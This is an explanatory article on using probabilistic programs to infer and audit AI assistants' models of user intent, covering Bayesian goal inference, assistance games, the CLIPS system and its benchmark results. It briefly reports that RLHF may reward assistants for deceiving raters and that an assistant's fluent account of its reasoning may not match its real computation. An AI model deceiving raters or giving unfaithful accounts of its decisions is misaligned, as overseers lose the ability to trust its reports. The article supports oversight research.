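# Probabilistic programs as auditable models of user intent in AI assistants

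## What is a model of user intent, and what would it take to audit one?

A model of user intent is whatever an AI assistant uses to work out what the person instructing it wants. Most instructions require one. Suppose someone opens a report in a word processor and types "clean this up" to the assistant. She may want it to correct the spelling, make the headings and fonts consistent, cut the text by half, or remove the reviewers' comments before the file goes to a client. Her instruction fits all of these, so an assistant that edits the file has in effect picked one.

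Some researchers who work between cognitive science and AI propose writing the assistant's model of its user as a probabilistic program. The program is an explicit account of how people's goals lead to their words and actions, and a computer can run it backwards to infer probable goals from what people say and do. This produces an intent estimate, which is a probability for each goal the user might have, given what the assistant has observed. Part of the appeal is that a person can read the program and check the estimate. The overseer is whoever does this checking, and may be the user, a safety team at the developer or an outside auditor.

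### Instruction, goal, plan and preference

The word "intent" can refer to a user's instruction, goal, plan or preferences, which are easily confused. The instruction is the words the user typed. The goal is the result she wants, such as a report with no spelling mistakes. The plan is the steps she expects will achieve it, including those she expects the assistant to take. Her underlying preferences, such as a dislike of software that rewrites her sentences unasked, will still hold for her next report. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), a study of how people make sense of each other's behaviour, also distinguishes general preferences, which apply across situations, from the goals that arise in each situation. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024)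 makes finer distinctions in an assistant called CLIPS, which represents the goal, the plan, the command and the command's wording as separate variables.

User intent here means the user's goal or the plan for reaching it. The distinction matters to an overseer because a mistake about either can look the same from outside. An assistant that returns a heavily rewritten report may have misjudged the goal, or it may have understood that the user wanted fewer errors but chosen a plan the user would have refused.

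### From evidence to an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for turning observations into an estimate. It combines a prior, the probability of each goal before the evidence, with a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the user had that goal. The result is the posterior, the probability of each goal after the evidence:

$$P(g \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(e \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

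Here $g$ is a goal, $e$ is the evidence, and the denominator sums over every goal under consideration, a set called the hypothesis space. The following example uses three goals and invented numbers. The assistant reads "clean this up" and then sees the user delete two paragraphs by hand.

| Goal | Prior | Chance of saying "clean this up" | Posterior after the words | Chance of deleting two paragraphs | Posterior after the deletion |
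|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread | 50% | 20% | 42% | 5% | 22% |
| Reformat | 30% | 40% | 50% | 5% | 26% |
| Shorten | 20% | 10% | 8% | 60% | 52% |

The words alone favour reformatting. The deletion moves shortening from last place to first, because it is a common thing to do on the way to a shorter report and a rare thing to do otherwise. (The sums assume that the words and the deletion are linked only through the goal, which is itself a claim about people that someone could dispute.)

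A probabilistic program packages this kind of reasoning as code. Staton, in *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Oxford, defines the field as "writing statistical models by writing programs" and illustrates it with an opinion poll that splits 51 to 49. What is the leading side's chance of winning? The program picks a true vote share at random and then simulates a hundred voters. Staton runs it millions of times, throws away every run whose simulated poll differs from the real one, and counts how many of the remaining runs have a true share above one half. The answer is 0.58. The same approach fits the report:

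```
goal   ~ choose(proofread: 0.5, reformat: 0.3, shorten: 0.2)
words  ~ say(goal)
action ~ edit(goal)
observe words = "clean this up", action = "delete two paragraphs"
return goal
```

The sign `~` marks a random choice. Out of 10,000 runs, about 230 will produce both the observed words and the observed deletion. The goal is to shorten in about 120 of those, which gives the 52% in the table. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, call this method guess-and-check. It is reliable but wasteful, discarding nearly 98% of the runs here, so practical systems use faster algorithms designed to reach the same answer.

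Goodman and colleagues write models as programs because code makes explicit the process that generates the data, and because small programs can be combined into larger ones. Their language, Church, also separates general knowledge from the specific question being asked. An overseer could therefore leave the first three lines unchanged and ask what the estimate would have been without the deletion.

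*Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017) presents three examples of goal inference, each in under 50 lines. It recommends having the program call existing planning software as a black box, so that the software doesn't have to be rewritten. This is sensible engineering, but a program's shortness helps an auditor less when important assumptions are in the code it calls. In the five lines above, everything contentious is in `say` and `edit`. Anyone can inspect these if they are six numbers in a table, but if `say` is a large neural network, the overseer can see little more than where it enters the calculation and what it returned.

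### A rule for what people do

The likelihoods in the table were simply assumed, but an assistant needs a rule that supplies them for any goal and any action. The usual rule is that people tend to act in ways that achieve their goals. Planning finds actions that reach a given goal efficiently, while inverse planning starts from the actions and infers which goal would make them a sensible plan. Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going, or she may have just posted a letter and set off on her next errand. Many goals fit a few seconds of behaviour, so the observer needs strong prior knowledge, as Baker and colleagues note.

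People also slip, dither and take the long way round. The standard way to allow for this is the Boltzmann choice rule, which Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, write in terms of cost. With the goal shown explicitly, it reads:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is the estimated minimum cost of reaching goal $g$ from situation $s$ when the first action is $a$. The rationality parameter, $\beta$, sets how reliably the person picks the best action, and a person who follows the rule is called Boltzmann-rational. Suppose the person has two possible first actions, leading to total costs of 3 and 5. With $\beta = 0$, they pick each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, they pick the lower-cost action 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 2$, about 98%.

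$\beta$ also controls how quickly the estimate changes. When $\beta$ is high, one step in the wrong direction nearly rules out a goal, whereas the assistant needs many steps to learn much when it is low. Someone has to choose $\beta$ or fit it to data, and its value determines how much an accidental mouse movement affects the estimate.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same backward reasoning to infer a reward function, which scores every situation, whereas a goal names only an end point. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined the problem as recovering a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), identified two faults with using this method to build an assistant. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward function of someone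 who makes coffee every morning will end up wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of serving the person's reward. The second, more fundamental fault is that the method assumes the person acts efficiently, as if alone, but someone who knows the robot is learning might well slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

Their alternative is now usually called an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what the reward depends on. In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, and a robot can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If the robot's average estimate of $\theta$ is between about 0.44 and 0.56, it does best to hedge against its uncertainty about what the person wants by making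 50 of each. Outside that range, it should make 90 of whichever item it expects to be worth more.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that any such game has an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's conduct depends only on the current situation and its belief about the reward. An overseer of such a robot would need to see only those two things. If the robot's average estimate of $\theta$ was 0.7 and it made 50 of each anyway, something other than the estimate drove the choice. But the theorem is about optimal play, so it doesn't guarantee that a real assistant works this way.

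### Assistants with nowhere to look

Most AI assistants in everyday use have no hand-written model of the user. They are learned end to end, meaning that a single trained neural network handles everything from input to action. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the dominant recipe as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns from example responses, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the network towards responses that human raters prefer. Given a report and the instruction "clean this up", such an assistant produces an edited report. The network may represent something about its user, which would be an implicit user model, but it was not designed to record that model anywhere. An overseer can ask the assistant what it took the user to mean and will get a fluent answer, but that answer may not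 describe the computation that produced the edit.

Laidlaw and colleagues also object that RLHF rewards deception, because raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful actions, and that it discourages the assistant from asking what the user meant, because it scores one response at a time. These objections concern what the training rewards, and many assistants trained this way still ask. The two designs also overlap. The assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built plays an assistance game with an explicit set of possible goals, but it uses a neural network to predict rewards and the person's next actions.

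### Five tests

Most systems could easily be made to print a list of goals with percentages beside them. Such a list is worth auditing only if it passes five tests.

1. An overseer can read the assumptions. The possible goals, their priors and the rule that links goals to behaviour are all there in a form that a competent person can follow. Anyone who reads the first line of the five-line program can see that removing the reviewers' comments is not on the list.
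2. An overseer can trace the estimate to evidence. Shortening rose from 8% to 52% because of the deletion, and taking the deletion out puts it back at 8%.
3. The estimate is accurate and calibrated. Accuracy means that the true goal tends to receive a high probability. Calibration means that goals given a probability of 70% turn out to be the true ones about 70% of the time.
4. The assistant acts on the estimate. When the probabilities change enough to matter, so does what it does, and no other hidden guess about the user is steering it.
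5. An overseer can correct the estimate. Adding a goal, changing a prior or telling the assistant that it has misunderstood alters the estimate, and the assistant's conduct follows.

A system can pass some of these and fail others. The program above is readable, but it would be wrong about any user whose habits differ from the invented numbers. An assistant that ignored all evidence and always reported how common each goal is among its users would be well calibrated but could not tell one user from another. A company could also add a readable, accurate estimate to an assistant that doesn't use it to make decisions, and auditing that estimate would not show an overseer how the assistant decides.

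Accuracy is also hard to check in practice, because the estimate has to be compared with the user's true goal. Researchers can do this in an experiment, where they assign the goal, but in an office nobody records the goal, and the user may not have settled on one when she typed the request.

### The case for explicit models, and two doubts

Tan Zhi-Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore who led the work on CLIPS, argues for explicit models in her *Research Statement*. Auditing is part of her motive, and she writes on her home page about building platforms for "more auditable AI systems with stronger algorithmic guarantees". The kind of assistant she proposes would tie each instruction to "a well-defined semantics", meaning that it translates the request into a formal statement that is either true or false of any given state of the world, such as "All second-level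 headings use the same font". A planner can then look for steps that are guaranteed to make the statement true. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so a plan that provably makes the fonts match doesn't help a user who wanted a spelling check.

Much of her case therefore depends on its other half, that the assistant should stay appropriately uncertain about the user's goals. If it assigns a 52% probability to shortening and 26% to reformatting, it has a reason to ask, or at least to start with something easy to undo. NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025), a promotional feature about her work, gives the example of a user saying "open the red door" when there are several red doors. An assistant that tracks its uncertainty can ask which one, or pick the door that keeps the most options open.

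Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, argue more broadly that people need machines that understand them and that they can understand. They want engineers to build in those properties explicitly, because properties that emerge by accident from training for other purposes may be brittle. They also see it as an advantage of probabilistic programs that people can inspect and edit them piece by piece.

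Some of the supporting argument is out of date. In a statement from around 2024, Zhi-Xuan described assistants based on large language models (networks trained to predict text) as too unreliable for widespread adoption, and in *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence* (2025) still stressed their trouble with long plans. Such assistants are now very widely used and often finish long software tasks by themselves. But the argument from auditing never depended on their being weak, and if anything it becomes stronger as they do more unsupervised.

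One early doubt about the approach is that people are too complicated to model. The Boltzmann rule represents human fallibility with a single number, while real users forget what they were doing, copy a colleague's habits and change their minds halfway through. Laidlaw and colleagues, who favour assistance games, warn that the human models in earlier ones can differ significantly from how people really behave. Collins and colleagues reply that people are far from perfectly rational but not so unpredictable that modelling them is hopeless. This is plausible, but it leaves open how well they can be modelled. The doubt is serious for an overseer because Bayes' rule always returns probabilities that add up to one. If the user's behaviour fits none of the listed goals, the least bad fit can still come out at 90%, and the overseer can't tell from that figure that every goal fits badly.

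The other doubt is that there are too many possible goals. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues write in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* that "the space of human goals is tremendously vast". In their method, the computation needed for exact inference grows in proportion to the number of goals, but that number can be very large. Ten independent yes-or-no decisions about a report make 1,024 different end results, and thirty make more than a billion. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, describes inference that scales to hundreds of possible goals, whereas the building game that Laidlaw and colleagues use as a test has more than $10^{400}$.

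Each goal added by hand also makes the program longer and harder to read, which is a reason to keep the list short. But a goal missing from the list has a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. If the user who wanted the comments gone deleted nine of them in front of the assistant, the five-line program would still divide its probability among proofreading, reformatting and shortening. Adding an entry for "something else" helps a little, but someone then has to decide how likely a person with an unlisted goal is to say "clean this up".

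## How does a probabilistic program infer intent from words and actions?

The program works backwards from the user's words and actions to what she probably wants. If the user has only two possible goals, the whole calculation fits on a page.

### A deletion and three words

Suppose the user with the report wants either to reformat it (A) or to shorten it (B), and the program gives each goal a prior of 0.5. She can start by deleting a paragraph or by reformatting a heading. The earlier example assumed a probability for each edit, but here the program uses the Boltzmann rule to calculate it from effort. The numbers below (invented, like the others in this example) are the effort she still faces after her first edit.

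| First action | Remaining cost if she wants to reformat (A) | Remaining cost if she wants to shorten (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a paragraph | 4 | 1 |
| Reformat a heading | 2 | 3 |

Deleting is expensive under A because she would have to put the paragraph back. The effort of the first action itself doesn't appear, since it cancels out if both actions take the same effort. She deletes a paragraph. With β = 1, the chance of that under each goal is:

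$$P(\text{delete} \mid A) = \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-2}} = \frac{0.0183}{0.0183+0.1353} = 0.119$$

$$P(\text{delete} \mid B) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-3}} = \frac{0.3679}{0.3679+0.0498} = 0.881$$

Bayes' rule turns these into a posterior of 0.881 for shortening. (It equals the likelihood only because the priors are equal and the two likelihoods happen to add up to one.) Then she types "clean this up". The program assumes that people say this with probability 0.6 when they want reformatting and 0.2 when they want a shorter text, so the posterior for shortening becomes:

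$$P(B \mid \text{delete, words}) = \frac{0.8808 \times 0.2}{0.8808 \times 0.2 + 0.1192 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.1762}{0.2477} = 0.711$$

An overseer can read something different at each stage.

| Stage | A | B | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.500 | 0.500 | Which goals are on the list, and how common the program takes each to be |
| Chance of the deletion | 0.119 | 0.881 | The costs and the β that produced these numbers |
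| After the deletion | 0.119 | 0.881 | How far a single edit moved the estimate |
| Chance of the words | 0.600 | 0.200 | An assumption about how people talk |
| After the words | 0.289 | 0.711 | The intent estimate |

Ratios show the weight of each piece of evidence. The deletion multiplies the odds of shortening by 0.881/0.119, or about 7.4, and the words divide them by 3. Applied in either order, these leave odds of about 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 71%.

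An overseer can also dispute an input. She might think 4 is too high a cost for a mistaken deletion, since undoing it takes one keystroke. If she changes it to 2, the deletion has a 50% probability under A, and the final probability of shortening drops from 71% to 37%. Changing this one entry in the cost table reverses the conclusion, and a badly chosen β could do the same.

The estimate doesn't settle what the assistant should do, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that if the assistant cuts text, the user faces a further cost of 1 if she wanted that and 8 if she didn't, since she has to notice what has gone and restore it. If it fixes the formatting, she faces a cost of 1 if she wanted that and 3 if she didn't. The expected costs are:

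$$\text{cut: } 0.289 \times 8 + 0.711 \times 1 = 3.02 \qquad \text{format: } 0.289 \times 1 + 0.711 \times 3 = 2.42$$

So the assistant should fix the formatting, even though shortening is the more probable goal. It should start cutting only if the probability of shortening is above about 78%, as it was before the user spoke. An overseer who saw only the estimate might think this choice is a mistake, so they also need to see how bad each wrong action would be.

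### How CLIPS gets from a goal to a sentence

CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) performs the same kind of calculation, except that a planner computes the costs and a language model provides the probability of the words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built it for tasks that a person and a robot do together. Their main test is a grid puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. The person wants one of four coloured gems, which are often behind locked doors. Each key opens one door of its colour and then disappears. The robot can fetch keys and open doors but can't pick up gems. It observes the person walk a few squares and then say something like "Can you pass me the red key?", even though there may be three red keys on the grid.

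In the notation of the five-line program, CLIPS's model of the person looks roughly like this:

```
goal ~ uniform(red, yellow, blue, green)
plan = joint_plan(goal)
at each step:
    person_move, robot_move ~ boltzmann(plan, β)
    if flip(p_speak):
        command ~ a few salient steps of the plan
        words   ~ language_model(command)
```

The first line is the goal prior, which treats the four gems as equally likely. The second models the person as planning for both players. She works out how she and the robot could best reach her gem, does her own part and expects the robot to do the rest. Without this assumption, the program would have to model her guesses about what the robot believes she wants, then the robot's guesses about her guesses, and so on.

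To find a joint plan for each gem, CLIPS searches outwards from the current position and estimates the cost of reaching the gem from there. It improves these estimates as the game goes on instead of solving the whole puzzle in advance. People differ in how much work they hand over to the robot, so the program uses four possible cost tables, all treated as equally likely. Picking up a key always costs the person 5 and the robot 1. Opening a door costs the robot 1 in two of the tables and 5 in the other two.

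The Boltzmann rule then gives the probability of each pair of moves. CLIPS puts a prior over 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32 and updates it as the person moves, so if she has been wandering, her next step counts for less. For their second test, set in a simulated household, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a different prior to match the less efficient behaviour there. This is reasonable, but it means they partly fitted the program's model of people to the test.

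The words come from the plan too. If the person decides to speak, the program runs her plan forward and keeps the steps that people tend to mention, such as picking up a key, handing it over or unlocking a door. It then picks up to three of these at random and writes them as a formal command, for instance that the robot should hand her a key and that the key should be blue. A language model that has seen 18 examples of commands paired with sentences supplies the probability that someone with this command in mind would use the exact words observed. Many commands could lie behind one sentence, so the program adds them up. With $u$ for the utterance, $c$ for a command and $\pi$ for the plan:

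$$P(u \mid \pi) = \sum_{c} P(u \mid c)\, P(c \mid \pi)$$

As an invented example, suppose the plan for the yellow gem could produce three equally likely commands, and the language model gives the observed sentence probabilities of 0.03, 0.003 and 0.0003 under them. The sentence's probability under the yellow plan is the average, 0.0111. If the plan for the blue gem never uses a red key, and the sentence has a probability of 0.0003 under all its commands, then the sentence is 37 times as probable under the yellow plan as under the blue one. Only this ratio affects the estimate, so it doesn't matter that the probabilities are all small.

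CLIPS therefore uses the language model only to estimate how someone with a particular command in mind would phrase it, not to infer what the person wants. An overseer can test these estimates separately by giving the model a command and checking which sentences it rates as likely. But the probabilities may depend on things unrelated to intent. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, warn in a later paper, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), that such probabilities are often sensitive to typos and text length. The model can also become unavailable. OpenAI had shut down curie, the model used for the gridworld, by January 2024, so nobody can now reproduce those results exactly.

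Other choices are in plain code but easy to overlook. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues decided by hand which kinds of action people mention, and they pruned the list of commands to keep it manageable. In the household version, no command on the list mentions the speaker's own actions, so if she says "I'll do the plates, you get the glasses", the program has to match this to a command about the robot alone. An auditor would need to read these rules as well as the main program.

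CLIPS also assumes that words tell the assistant about the user only through her plan. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, show what this can miss. Someone who asks a booking assistant for "the JetBlue flight" picks out one flight, but she could have called it the expensive flight or the early one, and her choice of description suggests that she cares about the airline. Their model of the speaker mixes two motives, getting the right flight now and describing her preferences for later:

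$$P(u \mid \theta) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta) + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for her preferences and $\alpha$ for how much she is thinking only of the present choice. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 messages from pairs of online workers playing a booking game, in which one player had secret preferences over eight features of a flight. They checked how often each model could pick that player's favourite from three flights it hadn't seen. The model that used only the flight the words referred to was right 52.8% of the time. The model that used only what the words said about preferences was right 57.8% of the time, and the model that used both was right 59.1% of the time. Most of the gain came from what the words said about preferences, which CLIPS's speaker model leaves out. That omission matters less in a game that ends with one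 gem than for an assistant that will edit the same person's next report.

### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

CLIPS updates its estimate after each observation, as in the report example, but the choice of observations matters. A joint plan predicts both the person's moves and the robot's, so it would be easy to count both as evidence by mistake.

In the report example, the probability that the user wants shortening is 71%, and it is now the assistant's turn to act. Suppose that under the joint plan for reformatting, the assistant should start on the fonts at once, so the chance that it does nothing is 0.1. Under the joint plan for shortening, it should usually wait while the user chooses what to cut, so the chance is 0.8. The assistant is unsure and does nothing. If it then counts its own inaction as evidence, the odds of shortening go up eightfold and the estimate rises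 to 95%. Another idle turn raises it past 99%, even though the user has done nothing in the meantime.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this failure, in which a robot that hasn't moved infers that the person's goal is one that needs no help. They note that earlier work on cooperative inference used the faulty calculation. Their remedy is the do-operator, a piece of notation from Judea Pearl's work on causation that separates seeing something happen from making it happen. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but someone who pushes the needle down learns nothing about the weather. With $a^h$ for the person's moves, $a^r$ for the robot's and $s$ for the state of the grid, the corrected estimate is:

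$$P(g, \pi \mid s, u, a^h, \mathbf{do}(a^r)) \propto P(g,\pi) \prod_t P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a^h_{t-1}, a^r_{t-1})\, P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\, P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

(This leaves out a term for whether the person speaks.) The last term of the faulty version is $P(a^h_t, a^r_t \mid s_t, \pi)$, which scores the robot's moves as though they came from the person's plan. In the corrected version, the robot's moves appear only as causes of the new state. If the robot has just opened a door, the program interprets the person's next step given that the door is open.

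The same rule applies to anyone who recomputes the estimate from a log. The actions of an assistant that is still guessing the user's goal reveal only its guess, so an overseer who counted them as evidence about the user would tend to confirm whatever the assistant already believed. By contrast, a bystander watching two people who both know the goal can learn about it from either one's actions.

### Choosing what to do

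CLIPS picks the robot's move by averaging costs over its hypotheses, as in the choice between cutting and formatting. Each hypothesis $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and an estimated cost $\hat{Q}_i$ of reaching the goal after a given move:

$$a^{r*} = \arg\min_{a^r} \sum_i w_i\, \hat{Q}_i(s, a^h, a^r)$$

In one of the gridworld problems, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS estimates that she probably wants the blue gem but might want the green one. Opening one door is the quickest way to the blue gem but puts the green gem out of reach. The robot opens the other door, which leads to both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with a rule that picks a goal at random according to its probability and pursues it. Under that rule, the robot opened the door that cuts off the green gem 66% of the time, given the same intent estimate.

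To save computing time, CLIPS ignores hypotheses with a weight below 0.02 when it averages over them to choose a move. This is harmless in a game about gems, but an office assistant with the same cut-off would ignore a 1% chance that the user needs the deleted pages for a court case, even though that chance might be reason enough to change the decision.

### The tests

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the gridworld and 25 for VirtualHome, a household simulator where the possible goals are 6 to 12 tasks such as laying a table. In one VirtualHome problem, the person puts out three plates and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the robot must infer that she needs three of each. The researchers based the problems on conversations they had watched in exploratory studies, but scripted the actions and instructions themselves and knew every goal.

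One hundred people in the United States also saw 15 gridworld problems each. For each problem, they ticked every gem that seemed a likely goal and chose which keys or doors the robot should act on. In the table, precision is the share of the chosen keys, doors or household items that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones that were chosen.

| Test and method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision of help | Recall of help | Length of plan (CLIPS = 1) |
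|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Gridworld: people | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| Gridworld: words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Gridworld: actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Gridworld: GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
| Household: CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Household: words only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Household: actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |

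Guessing among four gems would score 0.25, and no method could reach 1 because some problems leave several gems equally plausible. In both tests, words and actions together did much better than either did alone. A baseline that took instructions literally, without considering who was speaking or why, also did worse. In the gridworld, the better version of this baseline chose help with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.54. For instance, it fetched one red key when the person had asked for one but needed two. In the household, CLIPS brought everything the task required and sometimes a few unnecessary items.

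CLIPS's lead over people on the true goal, 0.74 to 0.67, is small for 30 problems, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.04. People also answered by ticking boxes, which is a cruder way to express a belief than giving a probability. The agreement between CLIPS and people is more impressive. CLIPS's goal probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average judgments, compared with 0.85 for the median participant, so CLIPS was closer to the average than most people were. This is evidence that the program interprets scenes of this kind as people do, though people can share the same errors.

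Actions alone scored poorly partly because, in the main test, CLIPS fixed its estimate once the person had spoken, often before her actions had revealed much about her intent. When the researchers let the estimate keep changing as she moved, recall from actions alone rose from 0.40 to 0.90. Her words mostly helped the robot infer her intent sooner than it could have by watching her.

Both figures for plan length come from a simulated person who followed a scripted plan, or a nearly optimal one if the script became impossible. CLIPS assumes a person close to this. In one gridworld problem, the person took an inefficient route to her gem, and CLIPS badly misjudged her goal. The robot then confidently did the wrong thing. The rule that draws goals at random sometimes got this problem right because it didn't always follow the estimate.

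### The comparison with GPT-4V is now history

GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of late 2023, scored 0.29, hardly better than guessing. It saw only the last frame of the animation that people saw, had no worked examples, and had to name the most likely gem instead of giving probabilities. Its answers show that much of the trouble was in reading the picture. It invented labels and missed which gems were behind which doors, but it reasoned sensibly about keys opening doors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that such a model might do much better if given the layout in symbols.

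In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) did something close to this. They adapted 16 of the CLIPS grids as text, wrote 20 scenarios and compared language models with 52 people. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4V, identified the person's goal in 85% of scenarios, DeepSeek-R1 in 80% and people in 80.4%. These results are about level, since one scenario accounts for five percentage points. The models needed seven worked examples and some extra rules to reach these scores. With roughly the same briefing as the human participants, GPT-4o scored 50% and DeepSeek-R1 60%.

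Newer models soon had less trouble with pictures too. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared several systems with people on an enlarged set of two-player puzzles. The correlation with people's goal judgments was 0.36 for GPT-4o, 0.78 for an explicit program and 0.81 for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In a one-player version where a key could open any number of doors, o3's correlation fell to 0.52 and the program's to 0.75. But when the researchers changed the rules so that keys opened doors of a different colour, o3 scored 0.79 and the program 0.74.

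In her May 2025 thesis, Zhi-Xuan still described CLIPS as much more reliable than language models on their own. By June that was no longer true of the best models on this puzzle, although the program did better with one of the unfamiliar rules. Later models still have trouble with spatial tasks. On the easy level of *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 82% on planning and people scored nearly 100%. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) recorded 132 attempts by such models to work a door or a switch, of which 115 changed nothing. Both tests measure how models move through a scene, but not whether they can infer what someone else in it wants.

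### Listing every goal and never asking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state two main limits. The first is that CLIPS considers every possibility in turn. It can do this easily in the gridworld, where four gems and four cost tables give 16 combinations. The number of possible commands grows faster. A plan with 10 steps worth mentioning has 175 subsets of up to three steps, and one with 30 has 4,525, before any pruning. The language model has to score each command that remains after pruning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that full enumeration becomes impractical as the numbers of goals, plans and commands increase, and they suggest sampling methods that concentrate on the likely ones.

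The second limit is that CLIPS can't ask questions. It has no way to produce words, and its rule for choosing moves would give questions no value, because the rule estimates the effort required under each hypothesis as if the robot will know the true goal from the next step onwards.

In the report example, acting at once has an expected loss of 2.42. If the assistant first asked "Do you want it shorter, or just tidier?" and got a clear answer, it would choose the right edit, with a loss of 1 whichever answer the user gave. It should therefore ask unless interrupting the user adds a loss of more than 1.42.

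Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this comparison into an assistant called REVOIR, which simulates the answers a user might give, updates its estimate for each one and asks only if the expected benefit exceeds the burden of asking. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule for a cooking robot, which asks when its uncertainty is high enough to justify interrupting. By that measure, the uncertainty in the report estimate, at 71% to 29%, is 87% of the maximum. But the simpler rule can prompt an unnecessary question, because if both goals called for the same first edit, the assistant could make that edit without knowing which goal was right.

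In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR had to respect users' unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. The users in these tests were language models. REVOIR handles open-ended requests by having a language model propose possible intents in plain English and score how well each fits the conversation. An overseer can still read the intents and their scores, but there is no longer a cost table behind them that she can dispute.

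## How far does the inference scale as the possible goals multiply?

CLIPS works through every possible goal, which is practical when the goal is one of four gems but not when it could be anything someone might want at a desk or in a kitchen. Researchers have tried sampling goals instead of listing them all, listing them much faster, and training a neural network to predict the goal piece by piece.

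### Where the cost comes from

The program has to solve a planning problem for each goal on its list. With $G$ goals, a budget of $B$ search steps for each round of planning and $T$ observed actions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues estimate that exact inference takes roughly $G \times B \times T$ search steps. This can become unmanageable when goals combine, because each combination adds to $G$.

If someone laying a table could want zero to four each of plates, forks, knives and glasses, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible goals. If the program takes 100 search steps per goal for each of 20 observed actions, it needs 1.25 million steps. Adding bowls, spoons, napkins and cups doubles the kinds of item but multiplies the work by 625, to 781 million steps for 390,625 goals.

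The person may also be wrong about where things are. If she opens an empty cupboard, perhaps she thought the glasses were in it. With three kinds of item and five cupboards, she could have 125 different beliefs about where they are, which makes 78,125 combinations with the 625 goals. There are even more if she can be unsure of a location. Planning is also harder for someone who can't see everything, because looking in a cupboard can be worthwhile just for the information. Zhi-Xuan reports that she and her collaborators can infer goals and beliefs together without solving that planning problem exhaustively.

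The number of combinations grows faster when the program must also model how users reason about the assistant, which CLIPS avoids by assuming a joint plan. Without that assumption, a program that considers ten possible goals for a user must also consider, for each one, ten goals she might think the assistant attributes to her. That makes 100 combinations, and one more level of guessing makes 1,000.

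### Keeping a small set of guesses

Sequential Monte Carlo is a general method for estimating probabilities from a limited set of guesses, known as particles, which the program revises as evidence arrives. For goal inference, it works like this:

1. Draw a batch of guesses from the prior. Each contains a goal and the beginning of a plan for reaching it.
2. When the person acts, extend each plan far enough to predict that action.
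3. Multiply the weight of each guess by the probability of the observed action under its plan.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, draw a new batch in proportion to the weights. Good guesses then appear several times and poor ones disappear.
5. If necessary, propose changes to some guesses, so that a goal that disappeared can return.

The estimate for each goal is its share of the total weight. In the report example from the beginning, proofreading, reformatting and shortening had priors of 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose ten guesses match these priors exactly, with five for proofreading, three for reformatting and two for shortening. The user then deletes two paragraphs, which has a probability of 5% under each of the first two goals and 60% under shortening. The goals' total weights become 0.25, 0.15 and 1.2, so shortening gets 75%, which is also the exact answer.

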